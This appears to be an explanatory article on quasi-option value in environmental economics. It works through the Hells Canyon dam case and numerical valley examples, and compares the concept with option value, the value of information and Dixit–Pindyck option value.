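# Quasi-option value and the preservation of diverse options under irreversible loss

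## Choosing now when one choice cannot be undone

Quasi-option value (QOV), a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to learn before a later decision if nobody takes an irreversible step now. It concerns when to decide as well as what to decide. Economists introduced it in 1974 while studying whether to develop wild land, and it has since become a standard argument for conserving species.

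The case behind the theory is a government deciding whether to dam a river in a wild valley. It can build the dam now, build it in ten years, or leave the valley alone. If it waits this year, it can still build next year, but once it builds, it cannot restore the valley.

The economists' valley was Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, the deepest gorge in North America. In 1962 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, chose a consortium of four private utilities to build one there, at a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Department of the Interior had a rival plan for the same site and sued. In 1967, as Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, the Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back and told the Commission to consider whether anyone should build there at all. The majority wrote that the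 record left "largely unexplored" whether delaying the dam would serve the public better than building it at once.

### The usual rule

An analyst advising on such a dam has to work with uncertain figures. The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth $125 million or $25 million, its expected value is 0.5 × 125 + 0.5 × 25 = $75 million, although it will never actually be worth that amount.

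The costs and benefits also fall in different years. Money in hand can earn a return, so a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar today, and analysts allow for this by discounting. With a discount rate of i a year, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B / (1 + i)^t

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, applied a discount rate of 9 per cent to Hells Canyon. At that rate, a dollar received in ten years is worth 42 cents today, and a dollar received in fifty years is worth little more than one cent. They estimated the dam's present value at $13.8 million using the 9 per cent rate, but at $18.5 million using 8 per cent and $9.9 million using 10 per cent.

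Net present value is total discounted benefits minus total discounted costs. When the figures are uncertain, the analyst takes the expected value of that difference. The rule is to build if expected discounted benefits exceed expected discounted costs.

One cost that is easy to leave out is the loss of whatever the valley would have provided had it stayed as it was. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, had once left it out himself. Banzhaf notes that in a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, Krutilla treated the appeal of wilderness as a value beyond economic efficiency, and so outside the calculation.

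A 1972 paper by Fisher and colleagues compared the value of damming a canyon with the value of preserving it. A conventional study would have credited the dam with about $2.9 million a year, roughly three times the $895,000 that fishing and hunting in the undammed canyon were worth in the first year. But the dam's benefit was the saving over the next cheapest way of generating power, and that saving would shrink as newer power stations became more efficient. Allowing for this cut the dam's net present value by about half. Meanwhile, demand for wild places was growing. In the case the paper singled out, the canyon's value to visitors rose at first by about 15 per cent a year, faster than the 9 per cent discount rate. Preservation benefits of only $80,122 in the first year would then have been enough to match the dam. The canyon already yielded eleven times as much, and Fisher and colleagues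 concluded that even the most profitable dam was not worth building.

That calculation was fuller than the old one, but it still treated the decision as final. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the normal procedure as comparing the expected value of developing with that of preserving and choosing the larger. Both options are permanent commitments, either to dam now or never to dam. The comparison omits the option of leaving the river alone for ten years and then deciding.

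### Uncertainty, irreversibility and information still to come

Waiting can be worth more than either commitment when the future value of the valley is uncertain, the dam is irreversible, and new information will reduce the uncertainty before the later decision.

An example with invented figures, all in millions of dollars of present value, shows what each ingredient contributes. Over the first ten years, the dam would yield 20 and the untouched valley 15. After that, the dam would yield 80, and the valley would yield either 125 or 25 with equal probability, for an average of 75. Building today is worth 20 + 80 = 100 and preserving the valley for good is worth 15 + 75 = 90, so the government builds under the usual rule.

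Now suppose that by the end of the ten years ecologists will know which figure is right. A government that waits gets 15 from the valley in the meantime. It then keeps the valley if it is worth 125, or builds the dam and gets 80 if the valley is worth only 25. Waiting is worth 15 + 0.5 × 125 + 0.5 × 80 = 117.5. This is more than building today is worth, even though the valley is still worth less than the dam on average.

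If everyone knew for certain that the valley would be worth 75, waiting and then building would yield 15 + 80 = 95, which is 5 less than the 100 from building today.

If instead the government could remove the dam at no cost and get the same valley back, it could build today, collect 20, and remove the dam after ten years if the valley turned out to be worth 125. That plan is worth 20 + 0.5 × 125 + 0.5 × 80 = 122.5, which is more than waiting is worth. The government would have no reason to wait, because it could act on the ecologists' findings whether or not it had built the dam.

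Learning is the easiest ingredient to overlook. Suppose the dam is permanent and the valley's value is uncertain, but nobody will know any more in ten years than today. If the government waits, it will face the same averages as before, 80 against 75. It will then build and end up with 95, when building now would have given it 100. The OECD chapter states that if nobody can resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

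The 1972 study of Hells Canyon analyzed a real decision that was irreversible but involved no learning. Fisher and colleagues divided a fixed area of land L into a preserved part P and a developed part D, so that P + D = L, and looked for the path of investment I that would give the largest present value of net benefits. They expressed irreversibility as the condition I ≥ 0, which meant planners could add to development but never subtract from it. Planners in the model knew from the start how benefits would change over time. Irreversibility still mattered, because it can be right to hold back a development that has net benefits today if people would soon want to undo it. But in Hells Canyon the case for the dam could only weaken with time, and the planners had nothing to learn by waiting, so the analysis favored building "immediately, if at all".

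Waiting for information can be worthwhile even if the information may turn out to favor building in the valley. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, gives the example of tropical rainforest, where people know the value of the timber and the farmland far better than the value of the standing forest. The prospect of better research should lead to more conservation now, even though the research may find that the forest is worth less than people think. In the valley example, too, the government ends up building half the time. That example assumes independent learning, meaning that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds.

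The term "irreversible" also needs care. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls two contradictory replies that he and Krutilla met in the 1970s. One was that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. The other was that nothing is, because enough money and technique will restore any place, or people will find something else to enjoy instead.

Demolishing a dam does not bring back the valley it flooded. Saturated banks can slide as the water drops, and sediment can leave the ground unlike what was there before. Some people would not accept even a restored valley, because they value authenticity in a landscape as others do in a painting. Burning fossil fuel to generate the same electricity is also irreversible, but there are other deposits and other fuels, whereas the Grand Canyon may have no good substitute. A step can be defined as irreversible if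 undoing it is impossible, or possible only at a cost or delay that defeats the purpose.

### How economists arrived at the idea, 1964 to 1974

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that some goods people consume individually also provide a collective service, and that society may do well to subsidise them where private firms cannot supply them at a profit. Part of that service is keeping the good available to people who might want it one day. The amount they would pay for this, beyond the benefit they expect to get, became known as option value. Graham-Tomasi explains that later researchers traced option value to risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected benefit for more certainty.

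Krutilla brought in irreversibility and applied it to nature in "Conservation Reconsidered," published in the *American Economic Review* in 1967. According to Banzhaf, Krutilla's basic point was that losing a unique landscape makes the people who care about it poorer in an ordinary economic sense. Krutilla observed that a preserved place can still be developed later, but not the reverse. He drew on Weisbrod to argue that a place could have value even to people with no present use for it. He added that industry was good at finding substitutes for scarce raw materials, but markets supplied too little unspoiled nature. In a piece for general readers the same year, Krutilla (1967) wrote of "large and in many cases irreversible changes" to the American landscape.

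Economists still lacked a model of a decision maker who expects to know more later. The 1972 paper hinted at one at the end, noting that early findings suggested uncertainty might call for "a kind of risk premium, or other adjustment" in favour of preservation.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) supplied the other adjustment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that, in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefits. They compared a decision maker who takes future learning into account with one who ignores it. Preservation is worth more to the first, and they called the difference quasi-option value. Their result does not require risk aversion. A government indifferent to risk would still wait in the valley example, because every comparison there is between averages.

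Claude Henry reached the result independently in the same year. From his paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974), economists took the general finding that someone who expects more information before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. This is the irreversibility effect, and it holds only under certain conditions. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested it on human subjects and found strong support for it in the subjects' choices.

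Arrow and Fisher concluded that their result justified "some restriction of the activity", not a ban on all irreversible actions. Fisher repeated in 2000 that irreversibility alters the balance of benefits and costs but still leaves a trade-off to make. In the valley example, building now can easily be the better choice. Suppose the dam would yield 40 over the first ten years instead of 20, perhaps because the region is short of power. Building today is then worth 120 and waiting is still worth 117.5, so the government should flood the valley permanently without first learning its value.

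Economists extended the idea to species because extinction is permanent and biologists have yet to study most species closely. *Aspects of Species Extinction* (Fisher, 1987) credits Krutilla's 1967 article with first showing how economic theory could apply to the problem. The same concern arises for AI models because developers are still learning how they fail, and a line of models that everyone had abandoned might be hard to rebuild by the time someone needed it.

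## What quasi-option value is and how to compute it

If a government waits before damming a valley, it can still build later, and by then it may know more. Quasi-option value measures only the advantage of knowing more, so computing it means separating that advantage from the advantage of still being able to build. Traeger (2013) does this in *What's the Option?* with a two-period model.

### The two-period model

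In each period the decision maker either preserves the valley or develops it. The choices in the first and second periods are x₁ and x₂, where 0 means preserve and 1 means develop. Development is irreversible, so x₂ must be 1 if x₁ = 1, but can be 0 or 1 if x₁ = 0.

The first-period benefit is u₁(x₁) and the second-period benefit is u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), both in present value. Here θ is whatever is uncertain, such as the future value of the untouched valley. In the first period, the decision maker knows only the probability of each value of θ. The decision maker learns the true value before the second period regardless of what anyone did in the first, so this is independent learning.

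The model needs four quantities. With E for expected value, the value of developing now is

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

No choice remains after that, so V(1) is the same whether or not the decision maker expects to learn anything. The value of never developing (n for never) is

V^n(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

A decision maker who postpones the choice but expects to learn nothing (p for postponement) can only compare averages. That person works out the expected payoff of each second-period choice and takes the larger:

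V^p(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

A decision maker who expects to learn (l for learning) will choose after finding out θ. The calculation therefore takes the better choice for each possible θ, and only then averages:

V^l(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

In both formulas "max" means the larger of the results for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The two differ only in whether the averaging or the choosing comes first, and quasi-option value is the gap between them:

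QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0)

Simple option value is the worth of being able to develop later even if nothing new is learned:

Simple option value = V^p(0) − V^n(0)

The 0 in brackets in every term of these two definitions means that nobody develops the valley now. Traeger therefore describes QOV as "the value of learning conditional on preservation" in the journal version of the paper, *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

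### The valley in figures

Suppose developing a valley now pays $10 million in this period and $40 million in the next, with all amounts in present value. Preserving it pays nothing in this period. In the next, the untouched valley will be worth $100 million with probability 0.3 or $10 million with probability 0.7, and the government could still develop it then for a payoff of $40 million.

| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
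|---|---|---|
| Develop now, V(1) | 10 + 40 | 50 |
| Never develop, V^n(0) | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 | 37 |
| Wait without learning, V^p(0) | the larger of 37 and 40 | 40 |
| Wait and learn, V^l(0) | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 | 58 |

QOV is 58 − 40 = 18, and simple option value is 40 − 37 = 3.

The 18 is the expected loss that learning prevents. A government that waited but learned nothing would develop in the second period, because development is worth 40 and the preserved valley is worth 37 on average. With probability 0.3, the valley is worth 100 and developing it loses 60. A government that had learned the valley's value would preserve it in that case, avoiding an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18.

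### Why it cannot be negative

Expecting free information cannot make a decision maker worse off, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

The algebra takes one line. Let A be the second-period payoff from preserving and B the payoff from developing. Whatever θ turns out to be, the larger of A and B is at least as large as A and at least as large as B. The same must hold on average, so

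E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

Adding u₁(0) to both sides gives V^l(0) ≥ V^p(0), so QOV is zero or more. Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann prove the same result with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions (Fisher and Hanemann, *Option Value*, 1989).

QOV can be zero even when there is a lot to learn. As Graham-Tomasi explains in his 1993 review, the prospect of information matters only if some possible findings would favour developing and others preserving. Suppose the valley's lower value were 45 instead of 10. The government would be just as unsure which value was right, and would still find out before the second period. But it would preserve the valley either way, since 45 and 100 are both more than 40, so QOV would be zero.

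### When to develop now

The net present value of the project is V(1) − V^n(0) = 50 − 37 = 13, which is positive, so an analyst following the usual rule would recommend development.

Traeger proves that a decision maker who expects to learn should develop now only if

Net present value > QOV + simple option value

The proof compares V^l(0), the value of waiting, with V(1), the value of developing. Subtracting V^n(0) from both leaves their difference unchanged, and turns the first into QOV plus simple option value and the second into net present value. In the valley, waiting comes to 18 + 3 = 21 and developing to 13, so the government should wait. The margin of 8 equals the difference between 58 and 50 in the table.

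Leaving out simple option value can lead to the wrong decision. If developing now paid 16 in the first period instead of 10, its net present value would be 56 − 37 = 19. That exceeds the QOV of 18, so an analyst who compared only those two numbers would develop. But waiting is worth 58, and developing now is worth only 56. The analyst has left out the simple option value of 3, which is how much more developing later is worth than never developing. It counts in favor of waiting because a government that waits can still develop later.

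Fisher and Hanemann give a shorter test for cases like this one, where development would be the better second-period choice on average. The government then expects to collect the 40 whether it develops now or later, so the 40 doesn't affect the comparison. Developing now is worthwhile only if the first-period gain exceeds QOV. In the valley, that gain is 10, which is less than the QOV of 18.

If the first-period gain rises to 25, the government should instead develop now, because developing is then worth 65 and waiting is still worth 58. QOV is still 18, because neither V^l(0) nor V^p(0) includes anything the government would earn by developing now.

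### What makes it larger or smaller

A second way of computing QOV comes from finance. A call option is the right to buy something later at a price fixed today, and a put option is the right to sell on those terms. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that QOV equals the smaller of a call and a put on the same project. In the valley example, a government that plans to preserve holds the call, because it can still develop if the valley proves to be worth only 10. The call is worth 0.7 × (40 − 10) = 21. A government that plans to develop holds the put, because it can still preserve if the valley proves to be worth 100. The put is worth 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. QOV is the smaller value, 18, because a government without information would already have chosen the plan with the lower expected loss from error.

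In this example, QOV is largest, at 20, when the probability of the high value is one third, because preserving and developing are then worth the same on average and the government has no basis for choosing between them. If the probability is only 0.1, QOV falls to 6, because the government would develop in the second period anyway and would seldom regret it. If the probability is 0.6, QOV is 12, because the government would lean towards preserving and would usually be right.

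The example so far assumes that the government learns the valley's value for certain, but research is rarely that accurate. Suppose an ecological survey is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever value is the true one. After a favourable survey, the valley would be worth about 67 on average, and the government would preserve it. After an unfavourable one, it would be worth about 19, and the government would develop it. Waiting is then worth 50.2 and QOV is 10.2, barely more than the 10 that the government gives up in the first period. If the survey is right only 60 per cent of the time, QOV is 2.4 and the government should develop now. Graham-Tomasi's review sets out the general result that more informative research never lowers a decision maker's expected payoff.

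The length of the delay also matters, because waiting postpones the project's returns. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now is worth −1 + 2 = 1. An investor who waits learns the return first and invests only if it is 4, so waiting gives a 50 per cent chance of a net gain of 3. Let β be today's value of a dollar received after the wait. Waiting is then worth 1.5β, of which 0.5β is QOV and β is simple option value. The investor should therefore wait only if β is more than two thirds. At the 9 per cent rate that Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti applied to Hells Canyon, a dollar due in four years is worth 71 cents today and a dollar due in five years is worth 65 cents, so waiting would be worthwhile if it took four years to learn the return, but not if it took five.

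### A calculation for wild corn

The valley's figures are invented, but Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly real case, a perennial wild relative of corn that botanists had found in a mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year. Breeders hoped to use the wild plant to develop a perennial crop, which would have become impossible if its habitat had been cleared for farmland.

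Fisher and Hanemann based their calculation on a simplified version of published estimates of US corn supply and demand. A successful perennial crop would make corn cheaper to grow, and they counted the resulting gain to farmers and consumers as the benefit of having preserved the land. They assumed a 25 per cent chance of a gain from preservation, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance of a gain from development, up to $7 billion.

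On these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, and QOV was $0.328 billion. By the shorter test, developing the land immediately was justified only if it brought in at least $0.328 billion more in the first period than preserving it. An analyst who ignored learning would have approved development for any first-period gain.

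The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, for which there was no real evidence. Fisher and Hanemann also admitted to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant by the time they wrote. They suggested reading the figure as the QOV in 1976, the year before the discovery. The example is useful mainly for showing what an analyst would need: the current benefits of each choice, the range of possible future benefits, and a probability for each.

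They also proposed that an economist ask a planner directly what information about future benefits would be worth, assuming the planner will not develop before it arrives. In the valley example, the right answer is up to 18.

### The dispute over its sign

Ten years after Arrow and Fisher's paper, Freeman (1984) argued in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* that QOV could be negative. If so, the prospect of learning might count against preservation even when the information would arrive regardless of what anyone built.

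Fisher and Hanemann (1987) replied in the same journal that Freeman had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation. Their working-paper version (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) traces the error through Freeman's own model. Developing brings a known gain B in the first period. In the second, development will turn out better than preservation with probability p, or worse by an amount h with probability 1 − p. When development is the better bet on average, the model gives

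QOV = (1 − p) × h

Net benefit of preservation = (1 − p) × h − B

Freeman had called the second expression quasi-option value. It is negative whenever B is large enough, but this only means that developing now is sometimes right, which Arrow and Fisher had never denied.

The valley example fits this model, with p = 0.7 and h = 60. When the first-period gain is 10, QOV is 18 and the net benefit of preservation is 18 − 10 = 8. When the gain is 25, QOV is still 18 but the net benefit is −7. Fisher and Hanemann were right on this point, and the inequality between averages shows that no choice of figures could make Freeman's claim true. Fisher and Hanemann's statement that QOV is "always positive" is slightly too strong outside Freeman's model, since QOV is zero when no finding would change the decision.

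Freeman also considered dependent learning, in which the information comes only from developing. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that their conclusions do not hold in that case.

### A correction, not an extra benefit

The two sides agreed about how to use the concept. Freeman had written that QOV is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately", and that it is a result of a properly structured analysis rather than an input to it. Fisher and Hanemann endorsed this and added that cost-benefit analysts tend to replace uncertain quantities with their averages. This gives the wrong answer when a decision can wait until the uncertainty has gone, and QOV is the size of the correction needed.

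Whether to add quasi-option value therefore depends on whether the analyst's estimate already includes the value of learning. An analyst who valued waiting at 40, using averages alone, has left out learning and should add 18. One who valued waiting at 58 has already included it, and adding 18 again would give 76. Such double counting always favours preservation. For example, if the first-period gain were 25, developing would be worth 65, more than the true 58 for waiting, but the government would refuse to develop because it had valued waiting at 76.

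Economists calculate the total economic value of a natural place by adding up the value people get from it in different ways, such as visiting it or simply knowing that it exists. Studies often include QOV in this sum, a mistake the OECD chapter warns against. QOV is what a decision maker gains by making decisions in a better order, not a benefit people get from the place itself. The chapter quotes a later textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who point out that anyone able to work out the best sequence of decisions does not need to compute QOV. The calculation would be "redundant because the best decision is already known".

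Computing quasi-option value shows how much harm the usual shortcut does, and in which direction. It also shows why waiting is worthwhile. In the valley, waiting has an advantage of 21, of which 18 comes from learning and only 3 from being able to develop later, so a government that doubted the ecologists would ever report should develop now.

Readers comparing published figures also need to check which definition of QOV each one uses. The OECD chapter eventually defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. For the valley, that gives 58 − 50 = 8, not 18. With a first-period gain of 25, it gives −7, the negative number that Fisher and Hanemann said was not quasi-option value.

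### Quasi-option value as a tax

Fisher and Hanemann also describe QOV as a "shadow tax" on development. This hypothetical tax is the amount that an analyst who ignores future learning should subtract from the value of developing to reach the right decision.

In the valley, such an analyst compares 50 for developing with 40 for waiting, and develops. A tax of 18 reduces the value of developing to 32, so the analyst waits. If the first-period gain is 25, developing is worth 65 − 18 = 47 after tax, and the analyst correctly develops. A tax of 12 would also have protected the valley in the original example, but with a first-period gain of 15, the analyst would have developed when waiting was still better. Only a tax of 18 leads to the right choice for every possible first-period gain.

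Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling this amount the quasi-option tax and keeping the name quasi-option value for the gain from learning. The two are equal when the government must develop all of the valley or none of it, but they differ when partial development is possible.

Suppose the valley can be developed in parts and the best sites are developed first, so each further part adds less. Let the first-period gain from developing a share d of the valley be 36d − 18d². The marginal gain is then 36 − 36d, which falls from 36 at the start to zero when the whole valley is developed. The second-period values are as before and proportional to the area. An analyst who ignored learning would develop everything, because every part adds something now and the government would expect to develop the rest later anyway. The correct tax is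 18 for the whole valley, or 0.18 for each hundredth of it. With that tax, development should stop when 36 − 36d = 18, at half the valley.

At that point, the gain from learning has fallen from 18 to 9, because half the valley has gone and information can save only the other half. The tax rate has not changed. It measures the value of learning lost with each additional piece of land, while QOV measures the total gain from learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some results for the all-or-nothing choice need modifying when development can be partial.

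The proof that QOV cannot be negative applies to the gain from learning, V^l(0) − V^p(0), but not to the tax. In his 1993 review, Graham-Tomasi prefers to call the tax quasi-option value, and he reports that it can be positive or negative in a sufficiently general model. A negative tax would mean that someone who expects to learn more should develop more now, even though the information can only help.

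## How it differs from option value, value of information and insurance

Economists have confused quasi-option value with several related ideas, partly because the names are similar. Weisbrod's option value is what people would pay to be sure of access to a place. The value of information is what a decision maker gains by learning before choosing. Investment analysts use "option value" in a different sense, and conservationists often defend variety as a kind of insurance. These values can differ widely for the same place, and a good argument for one may not support another.

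### Weisbrod option value

Weisbrod's example in 1964 was a privately owned park with something unique in it, such as giant sequoias. If the owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still cannot cover the costs, the owner will close the park. Some people who have never visited might want to go one day and would pay something now to keep it open, but the owner has no way to charge them.

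Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, review the long argument over how to measure that payment. A person's consumer surplus is the most they would pay for something minus the price they do pay. Since they may never want to visit, an analyst multiplies the surplus by the probability of a visit to get the expected consumer surplus. The option price is the most they would pay now, whatever happens later, to guarantee access. Then

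Weisbrod option value = option price − expected consumer surplus

Some economists doubted that option value differed from consumer's surplus. Millard Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay replied that people would pay extra for relief from uncertainty, as they do when they buy insurance. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that option value is always positive for someone who is risk-averse. Reiling and Anderson found the proof unconvincing because it assumes that a person who gets into a park without having paid for the option is exactly as well off as one who never wanted to go.

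Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that option value can be positive or negative for a risk-averse person, and Bishop (1982) reached the same conclusion in *Option value*. The sign varies because people pay the option price in all circumstances, including when they are short of money.

Suppose someone will have either $400 or $100 to spend on a holiday, with equal probability, and their satisfaction is the square root of the amount. Each extra dollar therefore adds less satisfaction than the one before, which makes them risk-averse. A visit to the park is worth $60 to them beyond any entrance fee, but they will want to go only if they have $400. Their expected consumer surplus is 0.5 × $60 = $30.

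Without the park, their average satisfaction is 0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √100 = 15. If they pay $19 in advance to keep the park open, it is

0.5 × √(400 + 60 − 19) + 0.5 × √(100 − 19) = 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 9 = 15

They are no better or worse off, so $19 is the most they would pay. Their option value is 19 − 30 = −$11.

Now suppose they would visit the park only if they had $100, because with $400 they would go abroad. The expected surplus is still $30, but they would pay up to $39:

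0.5 × √(400 − 39) + 0.5 × √(100 + 60 − 39) = 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 11 = 15

The option value is now 39 − 30 = +$9. The park is a comfort in hard times, so guaranteed access works like the insurance Lindsay had in mind.

Daniel Graham (1981), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Under Uncertainty*, pointed out that a flat payment is only one of many payment arrangements a person might accept. The person who visits only when they have $400 would refuse to pay a flat $30 but would accept a charge of $60 due only if they had the $400, even though that also averages $30.

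Economists disagreed about which measure analysts should use in practice. Schmalensee recommended expected consumer surplus, since the error could go in either direction. Peter Bohm preferred the option price, because nobody knows how likely each consumer is to want the good. According to a textbook chapter, *Option Price and Option Value*, economists now generally regard the option price as correct in theory, but analysts almost always use expected surplus. The OECD chapter on QOV reports that using expected surplus seems to cause no major errors. An analyst who uses the option price does not need to add Weisbrod option value, because the price already includes it.

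Weisbrod option value comes from people's attitudes to risk. The government in the valley example compares only averages, so it attaches no Weisbrod option value, but QOV is still $18 million. In the park example, nobody delays an irreversible decision until better information arrives, so there is no QOV, although Weisbrod option value is −$11 or +$9.

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that the cost of bearing a public project's risk becomes very small when the government spreads it over enough people. Where their argument applies, it removes most of the reason for counting Weisbrod option value but does not affect QOV.

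### Value of information

The value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do by learning before choosing than by choosing without learning. Jon Conrad treated it as equivalent to QOV in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980). Hanemann showed in 1989 that QOV is a special case, the value of information to someone who has already ruled out developing now.

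A decision maker who has not ruled it out compares the best plan with learning to the best plan without it:

Value of information = max[V^l(0), V(1)] − max[V^p(0), V(1)]

As before, V(1) is the value of developing now, V^l(0) the value of waiting and learning, and V^p(0) the value of waiting without learning. In the valley these are 50, 58 and 40. QOV is the gain from learning if the government waits, which is 58 − 40 = 18. But a government that expected to learn nothing would develop at once and get 50, so the value of information is 58 − 50 = 8.

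This affects how much a government should pay for research. If the ecologists charged $12 million for their findings, waiting for them would be worth only $46 million, and the government would do better to develop immediately. It should pay at most $8 million. If a court had already forbidden development in the first period, the government would get $58 million with the findings and $40 million without them, so the findings would be worth up to $18 million.

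The gap can be much wider when the research is less accurate. With a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting in the valley is worth 50.2 and QOV is 10.2. The value of information is 50.2 − 50 = 0.2, so a government that paid $10 million for the survey because of its QOV would waste almost all of the money.

QOV is larger in both cases. The abstract of Hanemann's 1989 article could suggest the opposite, since it describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by the value of information", and "bounded by" normally implies an upper limit. But in a working paper from the same year, Fisher and Hanemann state that QOV is at least as large as the value of information. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) had already stated this in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, disputing "recent claims in the literature" that the two were the same.

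The working paper is right because learning raises the value of waiting by the QOV, which is 18 here, and adds nothing to the value of developing now. The value of the better plan therefore cannot rise by more than 18, and it rises by less if the decision maker would otherwise have chosen to develop.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, set out the cases that Hanemann distinguished, in which the value of information is also a lower limit on QOV. The two are equal if the government would wait even without learning. If it would develop even with learning, the value of information is zero, but QOV can still be positive. If learning changes its decision from developing to waiting, the value of information is less than QOV by the amount the government would lose by waiting without learning. In the valley that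 loss is 50 − 40 = 10.

Hanemann also described QOV as the value of information after preservation minus its value after development. Once the government has developed the valley, it cannot act on the ecologists' findings, so the difference is 18 − 0 = 18. If it could restore the valley at no cost, the findings would be worth 18 either way and the difference would be zero.

### Dixit–Pindyck option value

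Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought option values to a wide audience with their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They were writing about firms that must decide when to spend money they cannot get back. Their option value is the value of being free to act now or later, with learning, minus the value of a now-or-never choice:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = max[V(1), V^l(0)] − max[V(1), V^n(0)]

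V^n(0), the value of never developing, is 37 in the valley. The result is 58 − 50 = 8.

Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = $173. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calculates QOV for the same factory. A firm that waited a year but learned nothing would still build, and its plan would be worth $545. QOV is therefore 773 − 545, or about $227.

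Economists nevertheless treated the two as the same for a while. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could use the large body of results on financial options. Fisher recognised that the interpretations differed, but reasoned that an option to postpone is valuable only because the investor will learn something, and that the information is valuable only because the investor can still postpone.

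The valley's figures show that the proof goes wrong when it cancels the value of developing now. Fisher replaced the value of never developing with the value of waiting without learning, which turns the Dixit–Pindyck formula into max(50, 58) − max(50, 40). He then cancelled the 50 because it appears in both maxima, which left 58 − 40 = 18, the QOV. But 50 is the larger number in the second maximum, so it cannot be cancelled, and the result is 58 − 50 = 8. With Fisher's replacement, the formula gives the value of information.

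Mensink and Requate (2005) refuted the claim in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, and Fisher conceded the point the same year. They divided the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and a "postponement value", the gain or loss from waiting without learning. In the valley example, QOV is 18 and the postponement value is −10, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 8.

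Aslaksen and Synnestvedt thought both accounts were incomplete. Fisher had overlooked cases in which someone who expected to learn nothing would invest immediately. Mensink and Requate had considered only those cases, and had left out the ones in which waiting is best whether or not the person expects to learn, and the two values can be equal.

Traeger gave a relation that covers every case. When waiting is the best plan and the project has a positive net present value,

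Dixit–Pindyck option value = QOV + simple option value − net present value

For the valley, this is 18 + 3 − 13 = 8. If the net present value is negative, the analyst replaces it with zero. If developing now is the best plan, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because nobody needs the option to wait.

The table shows how the three quantities change with the first-period gain from developing the valley. Everything else stays as it was.

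| First-period gain | QOV | Value of information | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 25 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

With a gain of −5, developing now is worth 35, less than the 37 from never developing, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 58 − 37 = 21. It exceeds QOV by the simple option value of 3, because under a now-or-never choice the government would also lose the chance to develop later.

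That row also resolves a disagreement about the value of information. The 2015 finance paper says Hanemann was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower limit for QOV, and offers cases in which the limit appears to fail. But the paper treats the value of information and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the same quantity. In that row, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 21, which is greater than the QOV of 18, but the value of information is also 18, so Hanemann's limit holds.

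Some of the confusion remains. The OECD chapter cites Traeger for the difference between QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value, yet it concludes that economists eventually recognised the two as the same.

Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value simpler for making decisions, since a positive figure always means that it is better to wait. If the value is zero, the analyst has to look at the net present value to tell whether the government should develop at once or never. With a first-period gain of 25, the value is zero because the government should develop at once. It would also be zero if the gain were 10 and the valley's lower value were 45 instead of 10, but in that case the government should never develop.

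QOV is more useful for explaining a decision, because a single figure of 8 does not show how much of the benefit of waiting depends on the ecologists.

### Insurance value

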